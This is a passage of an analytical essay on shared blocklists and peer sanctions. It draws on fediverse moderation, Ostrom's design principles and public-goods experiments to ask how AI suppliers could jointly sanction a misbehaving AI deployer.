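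A blocklist that requires few sources for an entry can give one source's prejudice too much weight. One administrator may block a server for sexual humour in its name, while most others see no problem. thenexus.today notes that a discontinued Oliphant list, which needed only one source for an entry, had caused much the same trouble as the bug at The Bad Space. It concludes that such lists are likely to include sex-positive queer servers and that administrators should avoid them.

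### Copying without checking

In 2015 the organisers of OSCON, a software conference, received a flood of angry tweets about a speaker. A community manager temporarily imported blocklists from two other people, each with more than 10,000 accounts. Slate (2015) reports that this blocked many people the conference had never meant to block, including the article's writer, who had to contact the organisers to find out why.

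When people start a blocklist by copying a popular one, they also copy its mistakes. The original compiler may later remove an innocent account, but the copies can keep it. Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues (2018), in *Online Harassment and Content Moderation*, call the wider pattern a "blocking contagion". They studied Good Game Auto Blocker, a Twitter list that targeted supporters of Gamergate, an online movement that its critics considered a harassment campaign. Many subscribers still found blocklists quite effective against harassment, which helps to explain why people accept lists they haven't read.

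Lack of time is another reason. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, the owner of a small Mastodon server said they relied on automatic updates because they had no time for anything else. Other moderators insisted on checking external lists for false positives before using them, but several participants said that a manual approach could take far too much work.

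Copying also undermines the consensus threshold, which is supposed to filter out individual mistakes. Suppose that a compiler uses five sources and lists any party that appears on at least three of them. Each source has a probability of 0.1 of wrongly listing a particular innocent party. If the sources judge independently, the chance of a wrongful entry is the chance that three, four or five of them make the same mistake:

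10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

Suppose a shared blocklist adds a party when at least three of five sources list it, and each source wrongly lists 10% of innocent parties. If the sources err independently, about 0.86% of innocent parties are wrongly added, or 86 in every 10,000. If three of the sources copy one upstream list with the same 10% error rate, the figure rises to 10%, or 1,000 in every 10,000. An error in the upstream list is then enough to meet the threshold, and when that list is right, the other two sources can't reach three by themselves.

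| Where the five sources get their entries | Error rate if three must agree | Error rate if four must agree |
|---|---|---|
| All five judge independently | 0.86% | 0.05% |
| Two copy one upstream list, three judge independently | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| Three copy one upstream list, two judge independently | 10% | 1.9% |

With three copies among the sources, even a four-vote rule does worse than a three-vote rule with independent sources. Raising the threshold helps, but a compiler also has to know who copies whom. Servers can also be connected in less visible ways. thenexus.today observes that some share moderators or have moderators who are friends, and that many administrators may believe the same unverified #FediBlock post. The extra protection from requiring several blocks is then "illusory". One proposed remedy is to count connected sources as one. In the worst case above, that leaves three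 independent opinions, and requiring two of them to agree would bring the error rate back to 2.8%.

### Retaliation and false reports

Some wrongful blocks are deliberate. *Parts of community cut off from floss.social* is one party's account of a privacy dispute with the server's administrator. After the administrator's team put the writer's account on hold, the writer moved to a youth organisation's server and announced why. According to the writer, floss.social then cut off that server too, although the organisation had no part in the dispute.

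Moderators may cut off another server during a dispute without intending revenge. A tech.lgbt moderator once severed the server's connections with strangeobject.space, hoping a short break would calm a hostile exchange. Users of both servers lost connections. Tech.LGBT later said in a statement that this was the wrong way to deal with hostility and that it had withdrawn the moderator's administrative powers.

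It is unclear how common retaliation is. Hassan, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web*, examined servers running Pleroma between December 2020 and April 2021. Among servers that others had rejected (Pleroma's term for blocked), the number of rejections a server received was almost unrelated to the number it imposed (a correlation of −0.033, where 0 means no relationship). The most rejected server, with 97 rejections, had rejected nobody. This suggests that rejected servers don't generally retaliate, but totals can't rule it out, because a server that imposed only three rejections could have aimed all of them at servers that had rejected it.

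A group can use false reports to get others to block its targets. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, one moderator said that right-wing users on commercial platforms report queer people's accounts in large numbers, and that the platforms often ban the accounts before investigating. The moderator worried that the same could happen with shared blocklists. This has not been measured on the fediverse, but the worry is plausible because if one group sends the same false report to five administrators, their decisions are no more independent than if they had copied a list.

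### Harm to bystanders

Collateral damage is the harm that a block does to users who broke no rule. To estimate how many such users there were, Hassan and colleagues used Google's Perspective tool to score public posts from rejected Pleroma servers from 0 to 1 for toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit content. They classed a user as harmful if that user's posts averaged at least 0.8 on any of the three. On rejected servers with more than one user, 4.2% of the users with public posts met this test. The researchers conclude that the other 95.8% may be collateral damage.

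Calling the 95.8% harmless is too generous, because averaging hides occasional abuse. Someone who writes nine friendly posts scoring 0.1 and one threat scoring 0.95 has an average of 0.185 and passes as harmless. About one post in twelve scored as harmful, roughly double the share of users who did. Perspective also scores only text, and the researchers note that sexually explicit material on these servers was mostly images and video. On the other hand, a person who swears constantly among friends may count as harmful. Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.5 raised the harmful share to 13.6%.

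The sample also covered only 1,620 of the roughly 96,000 users on rejected Pleroma servers. A server counted as rejected if even one other server had blocked it. Most rejected servers were blocked by fewer than ten others, so their users could still reach most of the network.

The figure is also weak evidence of whether the blocks were justified. Administrators often block a server because of how its owner runs it, and the researchers' own reading of 92 rejected servers supports this. They labelled about 91% of those they could categorise as toxic, sexually explicit or profane. Still, the study provides good historical evidence that most people on the rejected servers it sampled did not habitually post abuse. The researchers suggest that administrators use narrower measures instead.

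A list of individuals can also catch bystanders if its compiler adds people by association. In its early days, Good Game Auto Blocker started from a short list of prominent Gamergate supporters and added anyone who followed more than two of them. A journalist or researcher who followed those accounts to study the movement would have met the same criterion as a harasser, although a separate list exempted some accounts.

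Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 14 people who subscribed to the list and 14 who were on it. One woman on the list said that the moderators refused her request for removal because she had reposted two well-known figures. She also said that people harassed her after she was listed. The researchers did not check their interviewees' messages, so they could not confirm who had harassed anyone. The interviews do show that being listed can damage someone's reputation as well as get them blocked.

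### Lists of AI deployers

A shared list of AI deployers would have most of these problems, and some would probably be worse. Misidentification is one of these, because a fediverse server has a unique domain name, while an AI deployer may use a company name, several product names and accounts on several hubs. Unrelated firms can also have similar names, and hundreds of people may publish modified versions of the same open-weight model. A careless entry could therefore penalize the wrong company, or everyone who built on a model that one deployer misused.

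Evidence is also harder to check. Anyone who doubts an accusation about a public fediverse post can often look up the post. A conversation with an AI system is usually private, the system may answer the same question differently next time, and the deployer may have changed it since. If a host cannot reproduce a harmful answer shown in a screenshot, the screenshot may be fake, or the deployer may have fixed the problem. This makes false reports easier to create and harder for deployers to disprove.

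Competitors would have a strong motive to plant false reports. A fediverse administrator rarely makes money from another server's isolation, but an AI company can win the customers of a rival that loses its machines or its place on a hub. Suppose a competitor sends five hosts the same made-up report that a tutoring application gave children dangerous advice, using a different name each time. Three of the hosts suspend the application as a precaution, and a shared list that requires three votes adds it. Other companies then copy the entry. Every host acted in good faith, but the sanction rests on one false report. The person compiling the list could catch this only by asking each host what evidence it had and where it came from.

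Some accusers would also supply the deployers they accuse, and may compete with them. If a developer that sells API access cuts off a customer whose application competes with its own, the motive could be safety, commercial advantage or both, so it would be a mistake to count that decision as a neutral vote.

As on the fediverse, small hosts would be tempted to copy a list because they have little time to investigate and may find it safer to follow the list than to explain why they didn't. But a mistake would do more harm here. The moderator who could live with a mistaken block was thinking of a temporary loss of contact. A small company that loses its hosting for three weeks while it appeals may lose its customers for good, and they may lose a service they depend on, as Fenmoor's novelists would.

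## What does polycentric governance theory say makes sanctions hold?

When a shared blocklist goes wrong, it is often because nobody checked the evidence and the target had no easy way to appeal. Some farming communities dealt with both problems centuries ago with little government help, and polycentric governance theory bases much of its account of sanctions on them. The theory began with the study of American cities.

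### Polycentric or merely fragmented

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren answered the common complaint that dozens of overlapping cities, districts and agencies made American metropolitan areas chaotic and should give way to a single government. They called such areas polycentric. Whether the independent centres in a polycentric area work together as a system has to be established case by case. It depends on how far they take one another into account when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to a common body to settle conflicts.

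Without those connections, an area is fragmented. Two cloud companies that each ban a customer without knowing about the other's decision are fragmented. If they compare evidence and have a forum for disputes, they are closer to polycentric. The fediverse is in between, because administrators read one another's blocklists and warnings but often get no answer when they write to each other.

Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career testing the idea. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments and found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Policing in metropolitan areas was more efficient when many departments served the public directly, and also when only a few organisations ran shared services such as radio communications and crime laboratories. A similar division of labour might suit AI suppliers, which could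 share the cost of investigating a deployer and still decide separately how to respond.

She also studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. It is hard to keep people away from these, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for others. Many scholars expected users to ruin such resources unless a government or a private owner took control. Ostrom's team screened more than 500 case studies for rules that prevented this, but the successful groups' rules varied too much to yield a recipe. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, instead identified eight broader "design principles" that long-lasting groups shared:

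1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who watch for violations are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and repetition of the offence.
6. Disputes get a quick and cheap local hearing.
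7. Governments let the users make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small groups handle local matters and belong to wider organisations that handle the rest.

Ostrom called her list of eight principles speculative and did not claim that all of them were necessary. By 2009, she had accepted some refinements from later researchers but kept all eight.

### Water thieves in Castellón

Ostrom's best figures on compliance come from the irrigated land around Castellón in eastern Spain, where books of fines survive from 1443 and 1486. Farmers took turns to draw water from the canals, and a farmer with a dying crop had good reason to jump the queue. The books record 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second, and about 200 a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that roughly 1,000 households each had about 25 opportunities a year to do this, which gives a recorded theft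 rate of

200 / (1,000 × 25) = 0.008

or less than 1%. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times as many would make the rate only about 3%. The estimate depends on rough guesses about the number of households and the length of the rotation. The same 200 thefts also amount to one a year for every five households, so cheating was hardly unknown.

Castellón's rules allowed heavy fines, but farmers paid "a few pennies at the most". Two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book of fines again. Ostrom explains that most offenders normally followed the rules and had given in to temptation once. A heavy fine would have made them resentful, while a small one reminded them that someone was watching and reassured everyone else. Ostrom uses political scientist Margaret Levi's term "quasi-voluntary compliance" for people who follow a rule willingly as long as they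 expect most others to follow it too. Small penalties can sustain that expectation if cheats are likely to be caught, and in Castellón about a third of the farmers had an encounter with a guard each year.

Farmers could also monitor each other with little effort. In nearby Valencia, which had a similar system, the next farmer in line waited by the canal and could see whether the one before took too long. Guards also patrolled, supervised by an elected official who could lose the post if the water was not shared fairly. In Castellón, a third of each fine went to the accuser, and farmers started about a third of the cases.

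Valencia's farmers take their disputes to a water court that has met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral for centuries. It has no lawyers. The elected heads of seven canals question the people involved, and all but the head of the canal in dispute then decide the case on the spot. The same officials may meet afterwards as a committee to agree on what all seven canals should do when water runs low. This is an example of nesting, because each canal manages its own water turns and a joint body handles what no canal can manage alone.

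Some Japanese mountain villages had a longer scale of penalties for people who entered common land when it was closed. Occasional offenders gave the patrol some cash and sake, but more serious cases could lead to large fines, ostracism or even banishment. A former patrolman in the village of Hirano recalled finding thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetables before the official opening day. They thought the headman had set the date too late to save their crops. The village upheld its rule without treating them as thieves, and the penalty was a donation to the village school. This case resembles a dispute over AI safeguards more than water theft does, because the offenders thought the rule itself was wrong.

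### Talking, fining, or both

Field cases cannot show how much of the cooperation is due to penalties, so Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner ran a laboratory version, which they published in 1992. Eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool. Someone who had *e* tokens and put *x* of them into the pool earned

w(e − x) + (x / X) × F(X)

where *w* is the safe return per token, *X* is the number of tokens that the whole group put into the pool, and *F(X)* is the pool's total yield. Putting in more tokens gave a player a larger share of the yield, but it also reduced the yield per token for everyone. The group as a whole did best with 36 tokens in the pool. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64.

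Players who could neither talk nor punish put in even more than 64. When the researchers let them meet face to face between rounds, joint earnings rose sharply, although nobody enforced their promises and some people broke them. Other groups could not talk but could pay a fee to fine another player. They used the pool better, but spent so much on fining one another that they ended up with less, and a few of the fines looked like revenge. Groups that talked first and then chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum after subtracting the fines.

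The groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the 90% could overstate what a penalty system adds. Still, the result for fines without discussion suggests that AI suppliers may lose a lot and achieve little if they start cutting off deployers before agreeing on what counts as an offence.

### What later studies found

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the eight principles against 91 later studies and drew 77 detailed cases from them. A case counted in favour of a principle if a successful group followed it or a failed group did not. Each principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it, but the margins differed greatly.

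| Principle | Cases for | Cases against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 | 11.7 |
| Active monitors of any kind | 50 | 13 | 3.8 |
| Cheap conflict resolution | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Graduated sanctions | 25 | 11 | 2.3 |
| Nested organisations | 34 | 17 | 2.0 |

The evidence for graduated sanctions is fairly modest. Seven failed groups had them, and four successful groups did without. Having them on paper may not be enough. In one study of three forest communities in India, all had graduated penalties in their rules, but only the successful one strictly enforced them. The evidence for accountable monitors is much stronger, so a scheme for AI deployers may do better to start with them than with a list of penalties.

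These are correlations, and in some cases cause and effect may be reversed. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests in which those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards once a forest was already in poor condition. The reviewers worked at Ostrom's university, although they tried to limit bias by following each study's own conclusions. Their review is good evidence for the principles as a whole, but only for communities that manage natural resources.

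### How AI deployment compares

The next table applies the principles to sanctions that several AI suppliers might impose on the same deployer. None is fully met.

| Principle | AI deployers and their suppliers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Each company knows its own account holders, but nobody keeps a list of deployers | Missing |
| Rules that fit | Suppliers write terms to suit their own services, but one that drops a customer loses income while strangers benefit | Partly met |
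| A say in the rules | Some companies consult the public but keep the final word | Missing |
| Accountable monitoring | Developers can watch their own APIs, but nobody can watch a private copy of a model | Partly met |
| Graduated sanctions | Individual companies warn, throttle and suspend, but do not count one another's warnings | Partly met |
| Cheap conflict resolution | Companies hear appeals against their own decisions, and no joint forum exists | Missing |
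| Recognition by government | Companies can usually choose their customers, but competition law may restrict joint refusals | Partly met |
| Nesting | Regulators handle conduct that the law covers, but no wider body takes up the rest | Partly met |

A basic problem with applying this theory to AI deployers is that an excluded member can return under a new name. A farmer in Valencia could hardly do this because his water rights came with a particular piece of land, but Fenmoor could register a new company and apply to the same ten suppliers again.

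How much a supplier can observe of a deployer's activity depends on what it supplies. The developer of a hosted model can examine requests as they arrive, while a payment processor sees only the payments. Outside evaluators see more at some laboratories, although Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that they can look and warn but cannot stop anything. None of these monitors is accountable to the people a deployer might harm.

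Most suppliers can send a warning, which serves as a small first penalty. But Fenmoor could receive a first warning from each of its ten suppliers, and the tenth would not know about the other nine. Penalties cannot increase with repeated violations unless someone keeps a shared record.

Anthropic reversed roughly one ban for every ten appeals, which suggests that wrongful bans are common enough to need a good appeal process. But the company that imposed the ban also decides the appeal, whereas in Valencia the head of the canal concerned has no vote. A company also keeps the final say when it consults people about its rules. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people about how its models should behave and changed parts of its published rules as a result. OpenAI also rejected some of their proposals.

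### Strangers and outsiders

Lessons from villages may not apply to AI. The communities in Ostrom's cases had stable populations that shared a past and expected to share a future. People farmed the same plots for years and hoped to leave them to their children, so a reputation for honesty was worth protecting. They also had fairly similar wealth and skills. AI deployers range from anonymous hobbyists to some of the world's largest companies, and many have no shared past. Ostrom also chose her cases because they had lasted, and she says they show that self-government is possible, not that it is likely.

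A more serious objection is that the farmers depended on the same water. When one of them stole it, the victims were neighbours who could report the thief and whose cooperation the thief would need next season. Cox and colleagues discuss Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor's argument that this mutual vulnerability explains success better than the design principles do. Fenmoor's suppliers do not share its victims' losses. Even the third principle does not help much, because it gives a voice to people who live under the rules, and the target of a fraudulent message is not one of them.

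Defenders of the theory can reply that nesting makes large systems manageable. A cloud company has to know its own customers, but a joint body above it would need to know only the cloud companies, hubs and payment processors, which are far fewer and much harder to disguise. Ostrom also studied a larger case, the groundwater basins under Los Angeles, where cities, water companies and other users were pumping out so much that seawater threatened to ruin the supply. The users formed voluntary associations and negotiated limits, but their success also depended partly on the state, because they went to court and created special public districts.

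Rosenbacke and colleagues give an example closer to a peer sanction between businesses. When the United States had no central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house. If rumours spread about a member, the clearing house inspected its affairs and published the findings, and it could suspend or expel a bank that failed the inspection. Legislation later took over this role. But the clearing house knew exactly who its members were, and each bank had its own reasons to fear that a panic at another would spread.

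Cox and colleagues think that several of the principles, including conflict resolution and nesting, could plausibly work on a larger scale, though they did not analyse any large systems. For AI, nesting addresses anonymity better than it addresses harm to outsiders. Victims would also need the right to complain to a body that does not answer only to the suppliers.

### Applying the theory to AI in 2026

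Recent papers that apply these ideas to AI mostly classify existing arrangements or propose new ones. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) rates how well developed each of the eight principles is in projects that share data, computing power, models, knowledge or energy. Graduated sanctions are among the least developed, because these projects have few penalties short of exclusion. For example, organisations that train a model together without pooling their data can expel a member who misbehaves but do little else. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, which Garrido-Merchán describes as "a map, not a measurement". They also concern shared projects, so they don't conflict with the fact that commercial suppliers already have a range of penalties.

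Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older ways of holding people to account and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging for a host that wants to act first, although a collection of well-known mechanisms probably leaves out many that failed. They also acknowledge that governance theory does not show that their own proposals would work. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) includes polycentric governance among its principles but assigns enforcement to regulators and legal institutions, so it offers little on sanctions between peers.

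*Deliberative Curation* (2026) has the most concrete design, a set of rules for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Penalties start with a warning, then limit how often an agent can act, then suspend its privileges, and finally ban it. A warning may have no effect on an agent that keeps no memory between sessions, so agents and their operators can look up the rules and any current sanctions. The design also hides votes to stop agents from copying one another, and limits newcomers' influence so that one operator can't dominate a decision by creating fake agents. Shared blocklists have the same problem with copying, and false identities would be a problem for a list of AI deployers.

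But these rules govern a single knowledge base. To do the same for AI deployers, suppliers would need a record that covers many separate businesses, and they would have to decide how long an offence stays on it. Laukkonen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for AI agents between blacklisting, which punishes those that break norms, and deleting old histories, which keeps the market from stagnating and stops established agents from hoarding reputation.

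## Why do groups fail to sanction even when most members want to?

Applying a penalty uses up money or goodwill, so group members may leave it to others while still benefiting from the result. This is called second-order free riding. An AI deployer that saves money by ignoring abuse reports is an ordinary free rider, because it benefits from the public trust that more careful firms build. A cloud company that wants the deployer to reform, but waits for other companies to cut it off, is a second-order free rider. Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019) explain in *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions* that if everyone gains by leaving punishment to others, self-interested people may gradually stop punishing, and cooperation may suffer as well.

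The farmers of Castellón had some incentive to accuse rule-breakers, because an accuser received a third of the fine. A supplier that refuses to serve an AI deployer receives no such payment and loses a customer. If the deployer then reforms, the suppliers that kept serving it benefit as much as the one that refused.

### Ten suppliers and one host

A small model, with figures invented for illustration, shows how this can stop a sanction that all ten of Fenmoor's suppliers would welcome.

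Each supplier decides separately whether to cut Fenmoor off. A cut-off costs Fenmoor 10, but Fenmoor recovers half of that by moving to another supplier, which leaves a loss of 5. Answering its abuse reports and adding safeguards would cost it 22. Fenmoor complies if the cut-offs would cost it more than that:

k × 10 × (1 − 0.5) > 22

Here *k* is the number of suppliers that act. Four cut-offs cost Fenmoor only 20, so at least five suppliers must act to make it comply. Acting costs a supplier 2 in lost business and staff time. If Fenmoor complies, each of the ten suppliers gains 6, whether or not it acted, because it gets fewer complaints and runs less risk of a scandal.

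| Suppliers that act | Fenmoor's loss | Does it comply? | Result for each supplier that acts | Result for each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | – | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | No | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | No | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 30 | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 50 | Yes | 4 | – |

An outcome is stable if no supplier can do better by changing only its own decision. "No one acts" is stable, because a supplier that acted alone would lose 2 and Fenmoor would carry on as before. "Exactly five act" is also stable. If one of the five stopped acting, it would save 2 but lose the 6 it gains from Fenmoor's compliance. If a sixth joined, it would lose 2 and gain nothing, because Fenmoor would already be complying.

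The number of suppliers imposing the sanction is stable only at zero or five. With six or more, any one of them could stop and the sanction would still work. With one to four, the sanction doesn't work, so each could save 2 by stopping.

All ten suppliers would rather have five of them act than none. Together they gain 60 from Fenmoor's compliance and spend 10 to get it. But there are 252 ways to pick five suppliers out of ten, and each supplier would prefer to be among the five that do nothing.

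Suppose the suppliers can't discuss the sanction, and each acts independently with the same probability. A supplier's action changes the outcome only if exactly four of the other nine also act. The chance of that is at most about 26%, when each supplier acts with a probability of 4/9. Acting therefore brings an expected benefit of at most 0.26 × 6, or about 1.6, which is less than the cost of 2. A supplier that can only guess what the others will do should therefore do nothing, even though it wants the sanction to succeed.

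Some sanctions fail even when members coordinate. If Fenmoor can recover 80% of its losses by moving somewhere more tolerant, each cut-off costs it only 2, and even ten cut-offs cost less than compliance. In this model, the sanction cannot work once Fenmoor can recover 78% or more. Economists and criminologists call such a move displacement, and it can make a sanction fail even when every member supports it.

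If a supplier instead loses 7 by acting, no supplier acts, even one that knows its decision would determine whether the sanction succeeds, because it would gain only 6. Yet if five suppliers cut off the deployer, the ten suppliers would still be better off by 25 in total. The suppliers that stay out could compensate those that act, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

The model assumes that each supplier gains from Fenmoor's compliance, which favors Fenmoor's opponents. If compliance were worth less than 2 to a supplier, as it may be when the victims are strangers, that supplier would have no selfish reason to act. The model also assumes that the suppliers are equals, although they are not.

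### Students who pay to punish

Purely self-interested people would never pay to punish someone they won't meet again. Real people often do, as Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, demonstrated with 112 students in groups of four. In each round a student received 20 tokens and could keep them or put some into a joint project. The student then earned

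20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the group's total contribution

Each token contributed to the project returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who contributed it. In half the rounds, students could also see what each member had contributed and pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Cutting someone's earnings by 10% cost one token, and larger cuts cost progressively more.

Theory predicted no contributions and no punishment. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, students contributed an average of 18.2 tokens in the last round when they could punish, but only 3.2 when they couldn't. In groups whose members changed every round, the averages were 12.3 and 1.9. Students gave the harshest punishments to those who contributed far less than the rest. In a 2002 follow-up, the same researchers arranged the groups so that no two players met more than once. Contributions rose again,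 and the evidence suggested that people punished free riders out of anger.

Anger can therefore partly overcome second-order free riding. But these students knew exactly who had contributed what, and imposing a small penalty cost them very little. A cloud company has to investigate before it knows whether an accusation is true, and it answers to shareholders who may not share its staff's anger.

Another experiment tested whether people would choose to live with penalties. Before each of 30 rounds, 84 participants joined either a group whose members could fine or reward one another or a group without those powers. A fine cost the target three times as much as it cost the person imposing it. At first only 37% chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than the others, largely because members fined free riders heavily. By the last round, 93% had joined the group with sanctions and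 were contributing an average of 19.4 tokens out of 20, while the few people in the other group contributed nothing.

Members of the group with sanctions could still contribute and leave the fining to others. Yet 63% of those who moved there began to punish immediately. Punishing also became cheaper because there were fewer offenders. Towards the end, punishers earned under 2% less than members who contributed as much but didn't punish. The people who enforced the norm before it was established bore the highest costs, as would the first suppliers to cut off a deployer.

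Free riders in the group without sanctions soon had nobody left to exploit, which gave them a reason to join the group with sanctions. An AI deployer, by contrast, can keep its customers when it moves to a tolerant host. If it loses little by moving, it won't return just because there is a well-run group of hosts elsewhere.

### When people punish the cooperators

Penalties can also hit the wrong people. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran nearly the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with fines and ten without, and a fine of three tokens cost the punisher one. In every city, some students fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had.

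When fines were available, students in Boston contributed an average of 90% of their tokens, while those in Athens contributed 29%. The more that students in a city fined cooperators, the less that city's students contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In five of the 16 cities, the chance to fine others made no significant difference to contributions.

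Revenge is a likely reason some students fined cooperators. Students couldn't see who had fined them, but those who had just been fined were more likely to fine cooperators in the next round, perhaps because they guessed that cooperators were responsible. Fining of cooperators was also more common in countries where the rule of law was weak or where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Students in 16 cities can't represent whole countries, and the correlations don't establish causation, but the results cast doubt on the hope that peer sanctions will work best where formal law is missing.

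The threat of revenge gives Fenmoor's suppliers more to lose by acting. Fenmoor's customers might post a flood of bad reviews about the first supplier to refuse service, or a rival supplier might advertise itself as the one that doesn't censor. In the model, raising the loss from acting from 2 to 7 is enough to deter everyone.

People may avoid that risk by waiting for others to join them. Molleman and colleagues put participants in groups of three, in which two people could each pay to punish the third. They asked each potential punisher what they would do if the other punished and if the other didn't. Across two experiments, 584 people were willing to punish in at least one case. Of those, 43% would punish only if the other person did, 32% either way, and 25% only if the other didn't.

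Most participants in these experiments never punished anyone, so the percentages apply only to the minority who were willing to. Many of that minority would punish only if someone else did too. If Fenmoor's suppliers resemble them, a promise to act once four others have agreed could attract companies that would refuse to go first. A company that signs risks nothing if too few others join, although it may still hope that five others will sign without it.

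### A public answer to the question of what counts as wrong

A supplier willing to join others in a sanction must also expect them to see the same conduct as an offence. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* reports experiments in which people could move between groups with different kinds of sanctions. Peer punishment worked well, with little need for fines, when participants also had a chance to agree on how people ought to behave. Without that chance, peer punishment was less efficient and groups with an elected judge did best.

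*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) offers a theory of how separate parties can act together without a judge who has power to punish. In its model, a seller deals with two buyers and in each period may find a way to cut costs at a buyer's expense. Only a boycott by both buyers deters the seller. The buyers don't care about each other, and each has a private view of what the seller owes them. If one complains, the other can't easily tell whether the complaint is reasonable.

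Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not, but can't fine anyone or order a boycott. Both buyers now know which acts call for a boycott, and each knows that the other knows. Examples of such institutions include merchant guilds and village elders who explain local custom. Hadfield and Weingast call the institution's system of reasoning a "common logic".

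That solves the coordination problem, but a buyer still loses something by joining a boycott, even when the other buyer is the victim. It joins anyway because continuing to trade would show that it no longer supports joint punishment. The other buyer would then stop boycotting too, and the first buyer would lose its own protection against being cheated later.

This reasoning works only if the classifications meet three conditions. They must be stable, because otherwise a buyer could infer little from today's boycott about what the other buyer will do next year. They must be general and impersonal, so that each buyer can expect to benefit from the system too. The process for making them must also be open, so that a buyer with an unusual complaint can argue for its inclusion. A public list of unsafe deployers would not meet these conditions if its maintainer changed the criteria without notice,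 even if its entries were accurate.

Fenmoor's suppliers might usefully classify it as an offence for a host to leave a documented abuse report unanswered for 30 days. Suppliers can check that more easily than whether a model is "unsafe", and a public finding could make five of them confident enough in one another to act. In the illustrative model, a supplier gains by acting once it believes there is more than a one in three chance that exactly four others will act.

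The theory fits AI suppliers imperfectly, though. Its boycott works only if both buyers take part, so a single refusal destroys the system. If a boycott needs only five of ten suppliers, one can stay out without ending it, which brings back second-order free riding. The buyers are also potential victims of the same seller, while Fenmoor's suppliers mostly are not. Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an order can sustain itself under their assumptions, but they leave open how one starts.

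### Why a victim might keep quiet

A boycott also requires news of the offence to spread. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, found that the harshest penalty can discourage people from reporting an offence. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol work together in pairs that meet at random times, and nobody outside a pair sees what happens within it.

When a pair meets, each person chooses an effort level *a*. This costs them a² and gives their partner a + a². Someone who shirks while the partner works therefore gains a + a² that day. Someone who works gains *a* that day and keeps the benefit of working together in future, which is worth λa/r. Here λ measures how often a pair meets and *r* measures how heavily people discount the future. If only the victim punishes a shirker, people will work as long as

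a + a² ≤ a + λa/r

which simplifies to a ≤ λ/r. Suppose that λ/r is 3, so that any pair can sustain an effort of 3 without help from the third person.

A threat of permanent ostracism should sustain more effort. If everyone automatically learned of every offence, Ann would risk losing both partners by cheating one, and the three could sustain an effort of 6. If Carol instead has to hear about it from Bob, Ann might reach Carol before he does and cheat her too. That extra temptation lowers the effort Ann would sustain to 3.9, even if Bob always reports honestly.

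But Bob has a reason not to report cheating. Suppose Ann has cheated him, and he next meets Carol, who doesn't know. If he tells Carol, they both shun Ann for good. Bob and Carol then have only each other, so they can sustain an effort of only 3. That is worth 12 to Bob over time (3 today and 9 in the future). If he says nothing, Carol still trusts the group and puts in an effort of 3.9. Bob can then shirk and gain 3.9 + 3.9², or about 19, so he does better by hiding Ann's offence and cheating Carol himself.

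Bob reports honestly only if the expected effort was at most 3, which any pair could have sustained without ostracism. Ali and Miller prove that in communities of three or more, if people can choose what to disclose, permanent ostracism never achieves more than each victim's own refusal to cooperate.

Forgiveness gives Bob a reason not to cheat Carol. If Ann will eventually return, Bob can expect to work with her again, but cheating Carol would delay that because the others would first have to forgive him. Ali and Miller show that temporary ostracism can do better than permanent ostracism if people are patient enough or the community is large enough.

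People in this model can withhold evidence but can't invent it, so the model doesn't cover false reports. The result may also be weaker for suppliers that have little chance to cheat one another. In *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, Ali and Miller (2022) find that when both sides of a trade are tempted to cheat, traders report honestly only if the volume of trade is low. This limit disappears when only one side is tempted.

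A cloud company that is paid in advance and has a reputation to protect may gain little by hiding Fenmoor's conduct to cheat a payment processor. Two model developers that share safety warnings while competing for customers are more like Bob and Carol. The developers might give more honest warnings if an offender had a fixed way to be readmitted than if it faced a lifetime ban.

### Targets that are too big to block

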